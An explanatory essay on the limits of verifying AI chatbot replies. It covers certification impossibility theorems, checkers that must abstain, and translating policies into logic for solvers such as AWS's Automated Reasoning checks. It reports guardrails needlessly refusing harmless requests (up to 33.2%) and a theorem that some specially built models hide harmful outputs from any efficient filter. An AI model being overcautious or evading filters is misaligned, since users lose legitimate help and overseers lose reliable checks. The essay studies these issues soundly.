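Asking models to plan first did not help consistently. Letting them revise their answers or try five times raised the threshold by one or two rules at most. Five tries raised the rate of complete success by at most 22 to 24 percentage points. Independent attempts would have added more than 50, but a model that failed on a prompt tended to fail on it again. Generating replies until one passes can therefore take many more attempts than the average success rate suggests. If one reply in 200 complies overall, some requests may get a compliant reply at once, while others may never get one.

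If the airline had an exact program for each rule, it could still block every failing reply, so a low success rate would cause delays and unanswered requests but no violations would get through. But such programs check only the conditions written into them. When models passed a rule requiring a certain number of code blocks, they had left the blocks empty in 82.4% of cases. Vasileva also excluded rules about tone, novelty and factual accuracy, because no fixed program can judge them, so the results do not measure how often models would break (c) or (d).

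### Certifying a whole model

Instead of checking every reply, the airline might want to certify the model once, for every message a passenger could send. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no certification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable at the same time. Here "sound" means that the procedure never certifies a misaligned system, "complete" means that it certifies every aligned one, and "tractable" means that its running time is polynomial in the size of the system. Any two of these are possible together:

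| Properties kept | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | An exact solver for small neural networks | It may take exponential time |
| Sound and tractable | A quick calculation of bounds on a network's output over a limited region | It cannot certify behaviour outside the region |
| Complete and tractable | A procedure that certifies every system | It certifies misaligned systems too |

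The first of Agarwal's two arguments is that exact verification of even simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, and undecidable for systems that can run any program. If P ≠ NP, a sound and complete procedure therefore can't always be fast.

The second argument is that a fast procedure can run only a limited number of tests. Agarwal imagines a system that takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if $x$ is greater than some threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if $\theta \leq 0.05$. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those values, so tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 give the same results for both. More tests can narrow the gaps between tested inputs, but $n$ tests always leave a gap at least $1/(n+1)$ wide.

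This second argument works only if the procedure does not look inside the system. A procedure that can read $\theta$ can give the right verdict with a single comparison, and Agarwal's definitions allow the procedure to examine the system. If P ≠ NP, the first argument is enough to establish the trade-off for neural networks, but the claim that the trade-off would remain even if P = NP does not hold for a procedure that can inspect the network's weights.

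Agarwal also trained a tiny network, with 32 internal units, to keep its output at or above 0.5 across a square region of inputs. A fast, sound method certified up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may have broken the rule somewhere in the full square, in which case it was correct not to certify the whole square.

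As with Young's theorem, the worst case does not determine what is practical. Agarwal notes that exact solvers are usable for components of moderate size, such as embedded controllers. The trade-off also concerns certificates for whole systems, and some checks of a single reply are not subject to it. For example, comparing the amount field with the fare is sound, complete and fast.

Checks on individual replies also have a limit. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are models whose harmful outputs no efficient external filter can detect. These models are specially constructed, and the theorem does not show that any model an airline might use behaves like them.

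## Why a checker that is never wrong must sometimes abstain

A checker for the airline's rules against contradicting the policy (c) and misleading the passenger (d) needs broad abilities, because a refund reply can depend on almost any fact. The airline would also like a guarantee that the checker never passes a forbidden reply. Alan Turing doubted that one machine could offer both. In a 1947 talk quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems behind this remark do not limit how intelligent a machine can be if it makes no claim to be infallible.

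### Three properties that no system combines

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a precise version of Turing's remark. They consider systems that either answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes. If it is randomised, any answer that it gives with a probability above zero must be correct.
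- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proofs, tests or both, and may be mistaken.
- A system is *human-level* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a question, the system can also solve it with some probability above zero.

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted by people and human-level all at once. Accuracy is close to soundness, because the airline can turn any accurate system into a sound checker by blocking every reply on which the system abstains.

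### A program that reacts to its own certificate

The main proof concerns a checker $A$ that receives a program and answers "always stops", "does not always stop" or "don't know". In the simplest case, $A$ itself always finishes and never varies its answer. We write a program $G$ that does the following:

1. It runs $A$ on $G$'s own code.
2. If $A$ answers "always stops", $G$ loops forever.
3. If $A$ gives any other answer, $G$ stops.

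If $A$ answered "always stops", $G$ would loop and $A$ would be wrong. An accurate $A$ therefore never gives that answer, so $G$ stops. "Does not always stop" would also be false, so $A$ has to answer "don't know". But anyone who assumes that $A$ is accurate can conclude by the same reasoning that $G$ stops. $A$ is therefore not human-level, because people can prove an answer that it can never give.

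This proof fails if $A$ sometimes runs forever, because $G$ would then wait forever too. In the general version, Panigrahy and Sharan have $G$ read a record of a run instead of running $A$. Now $G$ takes two inputs, a program $P$ and a text $T$ that should be a complete, step-by-step record of $A$ examining $P$:

1. If $T$ is not a valid record of such a run, $G$ returns 0.
2. If $T$ is valid and ends with the answer that $P$ always stops, $G$ runs $P$ on the pair $(P, T)$ and returns the word "Not" followed by $P$'s output.
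3. Otherwise, $G$ returns 0.

The record is finite, so $G$ can check it in finite time. $G$ runs $P$ only if $A$ has certified that $P$ always stops. If $A$ is accurate, then $G$ always stops too.

Suppose some record $T$ ended with $A$ certifying $G$. Given the pair $(G, T)$, $G$ would run itself on the same pair, and its output would have to equal "Not" followed by itself. No finite output can satisfy this, so $G$ would keep starting copies of itself forever, and the certificate would be false. An accurate $A$ therefore never certifies $G$. This holds even if $A$ is randomised, because a single run that certified $G$ would leave such a record.

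If $A$ always finishes and does no harm itself, the argument extends to other properties of a program's behaviour, including whether it ever does something harmful. For example, an attachment might run the airline's checker on its own code and transmit the passenger's card number only if the checker approves the code. An accurate checker cannot approve the attachment, so the card number stays private, and staff who trust the checker can prove that the attachment is safe.

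A single sentence of prose can cause the same difficulty. Suppose the policy rules out claims after travel, and the assistant writes, "You may claim after travelling if our checker passes this message, and not otherwise." The message contradicts the policy if the checker passes it and agrees with the policy otherwise, so a sound checker has to block an acceptable message. Limiting the length of replies does not help, because the message is short and whether it is acceptable depends on the checker's verdict.

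### Planning, finite graphs and probabilities

Panigrahy and Sharan also apply the theorem to planning, where the task is to find moves that lead from a starting state to a goal, or to show that none exist. A running program can be treated as a planning problem in which the states are the contents of its memory, each move is one step of computation, and the goal is to stop. An accurate, trusted system therefore has to abstain on some planning problems even though there is a short proof that no plan works.

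Their result on graphs applies to finite problems, where undecidability does not. The task is to decide whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. For any size $T$, there is a network on which an accurate system must abstain if it runs for at most $T - c$ steps, where $c$ is a small constant. Yet people who trust the system can prove in a few lines that no path exists in that network.

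The proof uses a program that queries the system about whether the program itself will run for more than $T$ steps, and stops immediately if the answer is yes. Suppose $T$ is a million and $c$ is 100. If the system answered yes within 999,900 steps, the program would stop within a million steps, so the answer would be false. Pérez-Acle's result about time limits is similar, but this one adds that people have a short proof of the answer.

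Allowing some error does not remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan call a randomised system calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with probability $p > 0$, the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of $p$. They then build a program that runs the system many times on the program's own code to estimate whether $p$ is above or below one half. The program loops if $p$ seems to be above one half and halts if $p$ seems to be below. Any $p$ above zero would be too far from the program's actual probability of halting, so a calibrated system never answers "halts" for this program, although it halts with probability at least 0.99. This definition of calibration is unusual because $p$ measures how often the system gives an answer, whereas the term usually applies to stated probabilities, such as a forecaster's 70% chance of rain.

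### How much the theorem rules out

All these hard cases refer to the checker. An ordinary attachment that fills in a claim form does not run the airline's checker and then do the opposite of what it certified, so the theorem gives no reason to expect trouble with it. Panigrahy and Sharan agree that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. They also speculate that programs may come to call general-purpose AI systems often enough to make self-reference plausible. Even then, if someone sent the airline a program like $G$, a sound checker would block it, which would do no harm because nobody needs such a program.

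The airline could build a second checker $A'$ that assumes $A$ is accurate and so certifies $G$. But $A'$ would fail on a new program $G'$ built from the code of $A'$. $A$ can't safely assume its own accuracy either, because it would then follow the same reasoning as the staff and wrongly certify $G$.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws a pessimistic conclusion from a similar regress. It argues that if each general AI is supervised by another, the chain never ends, because every adequate supervisor has the same limits. The regress is a problem if the supervisor must settle every case. But a supervisor that may abstain can be far simpler than the system it supervises, like the few lines of code that compare a refund with a fare.

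### The difference from the Lucas-Penrose argument

The theorem resembles an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose later revived. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains, Lucas considered a machine that proves statements of arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "this machine cannot prove this statement". If the machine is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, the statement is true and the machine cannot prove it. Lucas held that a person can see that the statement is true, and concluded that the human mind is not a machine.

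The usual objection is that the person has to know that the machine is consistent. If the machine is supposed to match the person's own mind, the person has to know that their own reasoning is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians also make mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error.

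Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this objection by explicitly assuming accuracy, which is the purpose of their definition of trust, and they draw no conclusion about whether minds are machines. However, the human proof depends on that assumption. If $A$ were inaccurate and certified the simple version of $G$, the program would loop forever while everyone who trusted $A$ was sure it would stop.

The advantage of the people in the proof also comes from being someone other than the checker, not from greater ability. A program could email its code to an expert, loop forever if the expert replies that the program stops, and stop after any other reply. An expert who always replies and never makes a mistake cannot reply that the program stops, but colleagues who trust the expert can prove that it does. By the paper's definition, even this expert would not be human-level. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley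 made a similar point against Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which other people can assert consistently.

### A claimed limit based on complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues for a limit that does not involve self-reference. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a text $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity, while a million random letters almost certainly have high complexity. In the paper, $x$ contains an AI system's input, its output and the policy, and $P(x)$ is the statement that the output complies. Hasan concludes that no fixed, sound verifier can certify every compliant case once $K(x)$ passes some threshold.

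The theorem behind this conclusion is that for large enough $n$, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form

$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n$$

Suppose the verifier could prove, for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, that printing some string $x$ takes a program of more than $n$ bits. Another program could then search the verifier's proofs in order, stop at the first one of this form, and print its $x$. That program needs a description of the verifier, perhaps 10,000 bits long, and about 20 bits for the number $n$. It would therefore print $x$ using roughly 10,020 bits, although the verifier has proved that this takes more than a million.

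This proof is correct, but the conclusion about compliance does not follow from it. The difficulty is entirely in proving that $K(x)$ is large, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974, and a verifier does not need to prove that to establish compliance. Suppose the airline's rule (b) covers only the amount field, and a reply offers $380 on a $420 fare, followed by a million random letters in the message field. The reply's complexity is enormous, but a verifier can prove compliance by comparing 380 with 420. For undecidable rules such as the one about card numbers, any sound verifier will fail to prove some compliant cases compliant, but this follows from the older results and does not depend on the complexity of those cases.

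Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance. The proof can save the verifier a long search, but it does not let the verifier certify any more cases, because Hasan already counts a case as certifiable whenever a proof exists.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

People usually give the same answer to a question however someone words it. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* that an AI system that tries to do the same and always answers must make infinitely many mistakes.

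In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest possible time from two treatments, which deliver $a_1$ and $a_2$ per second. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the answer is two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If both rates are 1/2, any way of dividing the two seconds between them is equally good.

The difficulty comes from how the question describes the rates. Each rate is given as a program that takes a whole number $n$ and prints a value within $2^{-n}$ of the true one, and many programs describe the same rate. Bastounis and colleagues prove that for suitable collections of such problems, if we fix one description of each problem in advance, some system answers all of them correctly to within 0.1. Any system that must accept every description and always answer fails on infinitely many of them, even with unlimited time and memory.

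A hard question can contain the system's own code, as in Panigrahy and Sharan's proof. In a simplified version, $a_2$ is 1/2, and the program for $a_1$ prints 1/2 while it simulates the system answering this same question. If the simulated system recommends at least one second of the first treatment, the program prints only values slightly smaller than 1/2 from then on, so that only the second treatment is right. If it gives any other answer, the program prints slightly larger values instead. Any answer is therefore wrong, and if the system never answers, the rates are exactly equal.

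A system that can abstain avoids the paradox. Bastounis and colleagues describe one that runs for a set number of minutes, then gives either a correct answer with an explanation or "I don't know". With enough time, it solves every problem in the collection that has a single solution. It always abstains on the one problem with several solutions, however the question describes it. They prove that the time limit is necessary, because no program can always determine whether the system will eventually solve a given question.

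These assumptions are far from ordinary conversation. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate consistency with two versions of a question about who is taller, Lisa at 179 cm or John at 178 cm. Their theorem does not make such questions hard, because a program can compare two written numbers exactly in any wording it can interpret. The paradox also does not show that a checker must treat two paraphrases of a refund reply differently.

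The paper's claim that an AI system cannot be "almost sure" of its answers means only that no randomised checker can detect the mistakes with a probability above one half on every input in the collection. A checker could still be right about 99% of the questions that people actually ask.

### What to do when the checker abstains

A program can always decide whether a reply is valid JSON or whether the amount field exceeds the fare, so a checker for these rules never needs to abstain. But if the airline wants a guarantee for free prose or arbitrary programs, the checker needs a third verdict, "don't know", besides "permitted" and "forbidden". The separate verdict is useful even if the software blocks both forbidden and undetermined replies, because the assistant can rewrite a reply that breaks a rule, while a person needs to read an undetermined reply, which may be fine as it stands.

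The airline also has to decide how long the checker may run before it abstains. Passengers are waiting for a reply, so the limit might be two seconds. After that, the software forwards the reply to staff or sends a fixed message.

The guarantee covers only the replies the checker itself passed. If it settles 970 of 1,000 daily replies and staff misjudge 1% of the other 30, the airline will make a mistake about every three days. Passengers might also learn which requests make the checker abstain and fill the staff's queue with them, so the airline needs a fixed message to send when nobody can read the replies. A checker that abstains too often is of little use, so the airline should measure how often it abstains as well as how often it is wrong.

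Letting a language model answer "don't know" does not make its other verdicts correct. It may still pass the Denver reply instead of abstaining. To guarantee that every reply it passes is permitted, the checker would have to derive compliance from a written specification and abstain whenever it could not.

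## Translating ordinary-language rules and replies into logic

The airline's refund policy and the assistant's replies are both in English, so a checker has no formal specification from which to derive its verdicts. The main practical approach is to translate both into logic and compare them with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. Researchers call the translation autoformalisation when a machine does it. The solver is exact, so the verdict's reliability depends mostly on the translations.

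### A refund rule in three steps

Suppose the policy contains this passage: "We refund flexible tickets in full if travel has not begun. Once travel has begun, no refund is due." To check rule (c), which forbids contradicting the policy, a translator first picks out three statements that can be true or false: the ticket is flexible ($F$), travel has begun ($T$), and a full refund is due ($R$). The two sentences become

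$$(F \land \neg T) \rightarrow R, \qquad T \rightarrow \neg R$$

The second step is to translate the reply and what the airline knows about the passenger into premises and a conclusion. The passenger in Denver has flown the first of two legs on a flexible ticket. The assistant wrote, "Since you are stopping in Denver, we will refund your whole ticket." A good translation has the premises $F$ and $T$ and the conclusion $R$.

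In the third step, the solver checks whether the policy, the premises and $R$ can all be true together. They can't, because $T$ rules out $R$, so the reply contradicts the policy and the checker blocks it.

The reply never mentions that travel has begun, and the verdict changes if the translator fails to infer it:

| Premises in the translation | What the policy implies | Verdict on the promise of a refund |
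|---|---|---|
| $F$ and $T$ | No refund is due | Contradicts the policy |
| $F$ only | A refund may or may not be due | Undetermined |
| $F$ and not $T$ | A refund is due | Follows from the policy |

In the second row, the solver finds no contradiction, so a checker that blocked only proved contradictions would send the reply. A cautious checker passes a reply only if its conclusion follows from the policy. The third row is worse because a translator might read "stopping in Denver" as a change of plan before departure. The solver would then correctly prove that the refund is due, but for a passenger who had not yet left home.

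### Two translations, only one of them reviewed

Both translations require judgments about meaning. For the policy, the translator must decide whether travel begins at check-in, boarding or take-off. The airline does this once, and its staff can read the formulas, argue about them and correct them before any passenger is affected. The assistant's replies, however, need translating within seconds, a thousand of them a day, and usually nobody looks at the results.

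A favourable verdict can be right even if the translations are imperfect, provided that the policy formulas grant no more than the policy does, the premises are true of the passenger, and the conclusion includes everything the reply promises. If the reply offers a refund and a hotel room but its translation contains only the refund, the solver will not check whether the policy allows the hotel room. Errors in the other direction, such as a formula that omits a refund the policy allows, only block acceptable replies.

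But each of these conditions compares a formula with something outside logic. As Acar and Goldweber (2026) write in *Safe Autoformalization*, "no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence". The guarantee for the reply therefore cannot be stronger than the evidence for the translations.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has sold a checker of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. Its builders, An, Bayless and colleagues, describe its design in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, which opens with the example of an airline's refund chatbot.

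A language model first reads the policy document in pieces and writes variables and rules in a standard language for solvers. Software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. The customer's staff can read the rules as sentences with a fixed "if … then …" form, try test questions and investigate warnings about conflicting rules. This is a lot of work for a long document, since 274 pages produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

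For each reply, three language models write separate translations, and a solver checks whether they agree logically. By default, all three must agree before the system gives a verdict on the content. A claim is "valid" if it follows from the policy and the premises, "invalid" if it contradicts them, and "satisfiable" if it could be either. If the premises themselves conflict with the policy, the verdict is "impossible". The system returns one of three other results if the translations disagree, the policy's vocabulary cannot express the text, or the text is too complex.

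The solver is most useful when several conditions interact. In one example, a senior citizen with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly answers that this is not enough. Under the usual calculation, a $37.50 fee less 40%, plus a $10 processing charge and 10% tax, comes to $35.75. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using credits reduces the discount to 25%, but buying 15 of them brings the total to $35.34, which the visitor can afford. The solver found this case, while two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

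A valid verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The system may call this valid if the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine. The system also ignores text unrelated to the policy. It only reports its findings, so the airline's own software has to block the reply.

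### What the 99% figure measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and the 99% figure was still in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). A reader might conclude that the system recognises 99 of every 100 correct responses. The matching figure in the paper by An and colleagues measures something else, which they call soundness:

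$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{incorrect answers passed}}{\text{all answers checked}}$$

This measure is a rate that allows some errors, unlike soundness as defined in the first section. A checker that blocks everything scores 100%, so An and colleagues also report other measures.

They tested the system on 563 answers to questions about 59 documents, checking each answer three times, for 1,689 decisions in all. Of these, 1,131 concerned correct answers and 558 incorrect ones. The table compares the system with model judges, which are language models that simply read the document and the answer and give a verdict.

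| Method | Correct answers passed, of 1,131 | Incorrect answers passed, of 558 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations that agree | 169 | 10 |
| The same system with one translation | 317 | 27 |
| Three model judges that agree | 366 | 30 |
| One model judge | 400 | 35 |

The soundness of 99.4% comes from ten errors in 1,689 decisions. The system passed 1.8% of the incorrect answers and only 14.9% of the correct ones. Of the answers it passed, 94.4% were correct. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all answers it classified correctly, was 42.4%.

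The system's approvals were right 92.2% of the time with a single translation, compared with 92.0% for a single model judge. On this benchmark, adding a solver to one translation made approvals hardly more reliable than asking a model directly. Requiring three translations to agree removed most of the wrong approvals, but also nearly half of the right ones.

These results come from policies that no person had reviewed. An and colleagues also made the incorrect answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or reversing a claim, and note that language models' real errors may look different.

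The soundness figure also depends on the share of answers that are wrong before checking, which was a third in this test. If the airline's assistant wrote 1,000 replies a day and 10 were wrong, a checker with the same error rates would let through about one wrong reply every five or six days and hold up more than 800 acceptable replies a day. The assistant could fix some of these by rewriting them, since the solver reports which missing condition kept a reply from passing. In a test on six companies' policies, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%.

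### An airline's policy before and after review

An and colleagues also formalised the refund policy of the airline Ryanair, once automatically and once with several hours of human revision. They tested both versions on 44 correct and 18 incorrect statements and answers. The automatic version passed 11 of the correct ones and 2 of the incorrect ones, while the revised version passed 20 correct ones and no incorrect ones.

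Much of that work was deciding what the policy meant where its text gave no answer. Passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who waited and then flew. It is also unclear what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it.

Other problems were translation errors, which the solver helped find. An early passage denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, while a later one makes exceptions, including for passengers the airline refused to board. The automatic translation turned both into rules without exceptions. When someone asked about being denied boarding, the solver reported that the premises were impossible and identified the two conflicting rules.

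The test is too small to show that the reviewed version is safe. A checker that wrongly passes one incorrect answer in ten would still catch all 18 incorrect answers about 15% of the time. Around two-thirds of the test items had also been available during the revision. Even so, the reviewed version passed nearly twice as many correct answers without any new errors, which is good evidence that reviewing the policy is worth the hours it takes.

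### When translations disagree

If several translations of one sentence differ, at least some of them must be wrong or the sentence must be ambiguous. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) use this signal in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* to train a small, fast translator. A large model writes ten translations of each training example, and a solver sorts them into groups that are logically equivalent. They measure disagreement by entropy,

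$$-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of group $i$. It is zero if all ten translations agree and rises as they spread over more groups. When entropy is low, the method takes a translation from the largest group. When it is moderate, a language model chooses between the two largest groups. When it is high, the method combines the two leading translations or discards the example.

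On FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems on open-ended subjects, the trained model's first translation was equivalent to the reference 44.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% before training. With ten attempts, at least one was equivalent 55.2% of the time. Some of the first translations that didn't match may have been legitimate readings that the reference formulas left out. The trained model took about 4 seconds per translation, while the large model took almost 17, which matters if the airline has to translate every reply.

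The most common translation of a rule can also be wrong. Acar and Goldweber describe a rule that all "methods" in a web service (the operations it offers) must have logging switched on. Of ten translations, four required logging only if the service had any methods, while three required at least one method and logging for all of them. A service with no methods satisfies the first formula and breaks the second. AWS treats that case as a violation, so choosing the most common translation would have let it through.

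Their alternative is to look for a formula that is certainly strict enough, meaning that it permits nothing the rule's author means to forbid. The method has three steps:

1. A language model writes about ten candidate formulas.
2. A solver arranges them from strict to lenient.
3. Starting with the strictest, a language model considers each more lenient neighbour and answers one question: do the additional cases that this formula would permit still obey the English rule?

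The search moves on only if the answer is yes. Only a mistaken "yes" can let a violation through, since a mistaken "no" leaves the airline with a formula that is stricter than necessary. Acar and Goldweber give a machine-checked proof that the result is safe if every "yes" is right. The theorem thus depends on a language model's judgement, but that judgement is smaller and more specific than deciding whether an entire formula matches an entire sentence.

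The test of the method covered 64 rules about cloud services. For 44 of them, all the candidate formulas were equivalent, so the choice made no difference. On the other 20, an expert judged the method's choice safe every time, while majority voting chose an unsafe formula five times. Asking the same language model about each whole formula separately also led to an unsafe choice in five cases, and in six more the model rejected every candidate.

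In a larger test on 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber found three unsafe choices. In ten more cases, none of the candidates was strict enough. Their software did not detect these cases because it assumes that the strictest candidates are safe, and people found them by hand. Counting the ten as abstentions gives a success rate of up to 98%, but an unattended system would have enforced a faulty formula in those cases too. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the candidates and answered the questions, so it could have misread a rule the same way each time.

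The safe direction for a translation error depends on how the airline uses the formula. If the formula enforces a rule against attachments, any error should make it stricter than the rule. In the Denver example, however, the solver uses the refund policy to prove that a refund is due. A stronger formula would make more promises provable, so the formula should claim no more than the policy does.

### Comparing a formula with its sentence

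Another way to test a translation is a round-trip check, in which a language model turns the formula back into English, and sometimes into logic again, and a program looks for differences between the versions. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses such differences to identify which translation step failed, and repairs only that step.

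Translating a formula into English and back can preserve a mistake. Suppose the translator has wrongly recorded that the Denver passenger has not begun to travel. The formula becomes the English sentence "A passenger who has not begun to travel is due a refund," which translates back into the same formula. A check that compares only the two formulas misses the mistake because it doesn't use the original reply.

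Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, tested an adapted check of this kind on one set of simple reasoning sentences. It accepted 90.3% of correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of deliberately altered ones. On longer sentences, it accepted less than 1% of correct formulas. Clark and Katz used small language models and did not reproduce any published system exactly, so stronger versions of the check may do better.

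Their own system avoids asking a language model for the verdict. A hand-written grammar of English derives the possible readings of a sentence, and fixed rules turn each reading into logic. "Every student read a book", for example, can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book. A solver then compares the proposed formula with each reading, and the system returns one of four verdicts:

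- *Certified* means that the formula is equivalent to at least one reading.
- *Not derivable* means that the search was complete and no reading the system supports is equivalent.
- *Abstain* means that the search was incomplete, the solver ran out of time, or the system could not interpret the sentence.
- *Invalid candidate* means that the formula is malformed.

The system gave the right verdict on all 2,000 sentences, each of which had seven to ten predicates and half of which were paired with an altered formula. The best small model judge scored 74.4%. The system's few errors on formulas written by language models came from grammatical readings that people rarely intend. For the same reason, it could certify "Some tickets are not refundable" as meaning that no ticket is refundable.

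Clark and Katz also used the system to decide which questions a solver should answer. The solver answered only if every sentence in the problem had a certified translation. All of its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions in three collections. Each collection uses a controlled form of English and has its own translation rules, so coverage would presumably be lower for ordinary correspondence.

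The Denver reply shows another limit. The grammar can establish the meaning of "you are stopping in Denver", but the system matches predicates to the words of the sentence. It would not certify "travel has begun", which is the premise the airline needs. A faithful translation would therefore leave out the fact that makes the reply wrong, and someone would still have to supply the link between stopping in Denver and having begun travel.

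Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, test a formula on concrete cases instead. For the airline's policy, a language model might suggest that a passenger with a flexible ticket who is still at home can get a refund, and that one who has flown the first leg cannot. The solver checks that the formula allows a refund in the first case and rules it out in the second. On five sets of reasoning problems, between 21.7% and 75.2% of the answers passed such tests. At least 94% of the answers that passed were right, and all of them were right once faulty answer keys were corrected. Such tests would catch a mistranslated policy more readily than a mistranslated reply, because a reply about one passenger offers few other cases to try.

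### A formal rule with a judgement inside

Some rules are easy to write in logic because the formula leaves the difficult word undefined. The airline could express rule (d) as "if a reply is misleading, block it". A solver could apply this rule correctly, but something else would first have to determine whether the reply was misleading.

*PL-Guard* by Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) makes this division openly. The policy consists of logical rules over predicates such as "harmful request" and "harmful response". For each predicate, a language model reads the user's request and the assistant's reply, and the system compares the probabilities it gives to the words "True" and "False":

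$$\hat{p} = \frac{q^T}{q^T + q^F}$$

Here $q^T$ is the model's probability for "True" and $q^F$ its probability for "False". A program for probabilistic logic combines these numbers according to the rules. Suppose a response breaks a rule if it and the request are both harmful, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the request is harmful and 0.6 that the response is. If the two are independent, the probability that the response breaks the rule is 0.54. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system recommends refusing or rewriting. If the second probability had been 0.5, the result would have been 0.45, and this rule would not have triggered that recommendation. The multiplication is exact in both cases, but the decision depends on the model's estimate of whether the response is harmful.

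Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that can look harmful. They used a second language model to judge the results.

| Method | Harmful requests that got harmful help | Harmless requests refused or needlessly limited |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Model judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

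PL-Guard let through one harmful reply where the model judge let through twelve, but it refused or limited 36 harmless requests, compared with 13. It could have let through fewer harmful replies because it was stricter as much as because it reasoned better. Its clearer advantage is that the airline's staff could see which predicate caused a decision and adjust it. Dividing the policy into 16 more specific predicates instead of 4 reduced both kinds of error, but using 24 made no further difference. A language model still has to decide whether each predicate holds, however specific it is.

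### Making translation errors rare and visible

Defenders of the approach can reply that the airline does not need a perfect translator for all of English, because it can restrict the vocabulary, have people review the formulas, and abstain when translations disagree. The evidence supports this reply best for rules that organisations write themselves.

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) translates requirements about who may access which data into policies. The system divides the work into small pieces, such as one attribute or one condition, and a person or a language model approves each piece before the system writes the full policy. In 200 test cases, 89.0% of the policies permitted exactly the same requests as a reference policy, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

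The choice of vocabulary remains a weak point. In one example, a musician wants to let band members download an album. If the vocabulary records only that a user has the role "band member", members of every band can download it. All later checks use the same vocabulary and cannot detect the mistake, so a reviewer has to notice it at the start. In a test with requests from healthcare, education and conference management, the system's vocabulary could express 270 of 316 requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. The vocabulary could not express 46 of the 48 failed requests, and software can at least report those.

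Driving law poses the same problem. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a paper on translation into a logic of event sequences, reports that missing vocabulary was the main obstacle to formalising it. The researchers also removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. On the strictest remaining sets, their system was right 96.4% and 100% of the time. An airline can similarly rewrite each sentence in its own policy that has two readings, but it has much less control over what passengers write.

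Replies are harder to translate than rules, and the best results come from taking facts out of the prose wherever possible. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, check reports on damaged medical devices. Their software compares dates, numbers and identifiers exactly, so it detects a serial number that ends in the letter O instead of a zero. For free text, it measures similarity of meaning, because formal methods are not expressive enough. It detected over 83% of invented dates, numbers and identifiers, and 72% of invented details in free text.

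The airline could treat the Denver problem similarly by defining $T$ as "the booking system shows a flown leg". The premise would then come from a database, so the translator would not have to infer it from a remark about Denver. The translator would still have to find every promise in the reply, but that is a narrower task. The airline could also tell the assistant to put its promises in separate fields, and a solver could then apply the policy to those fields directly.

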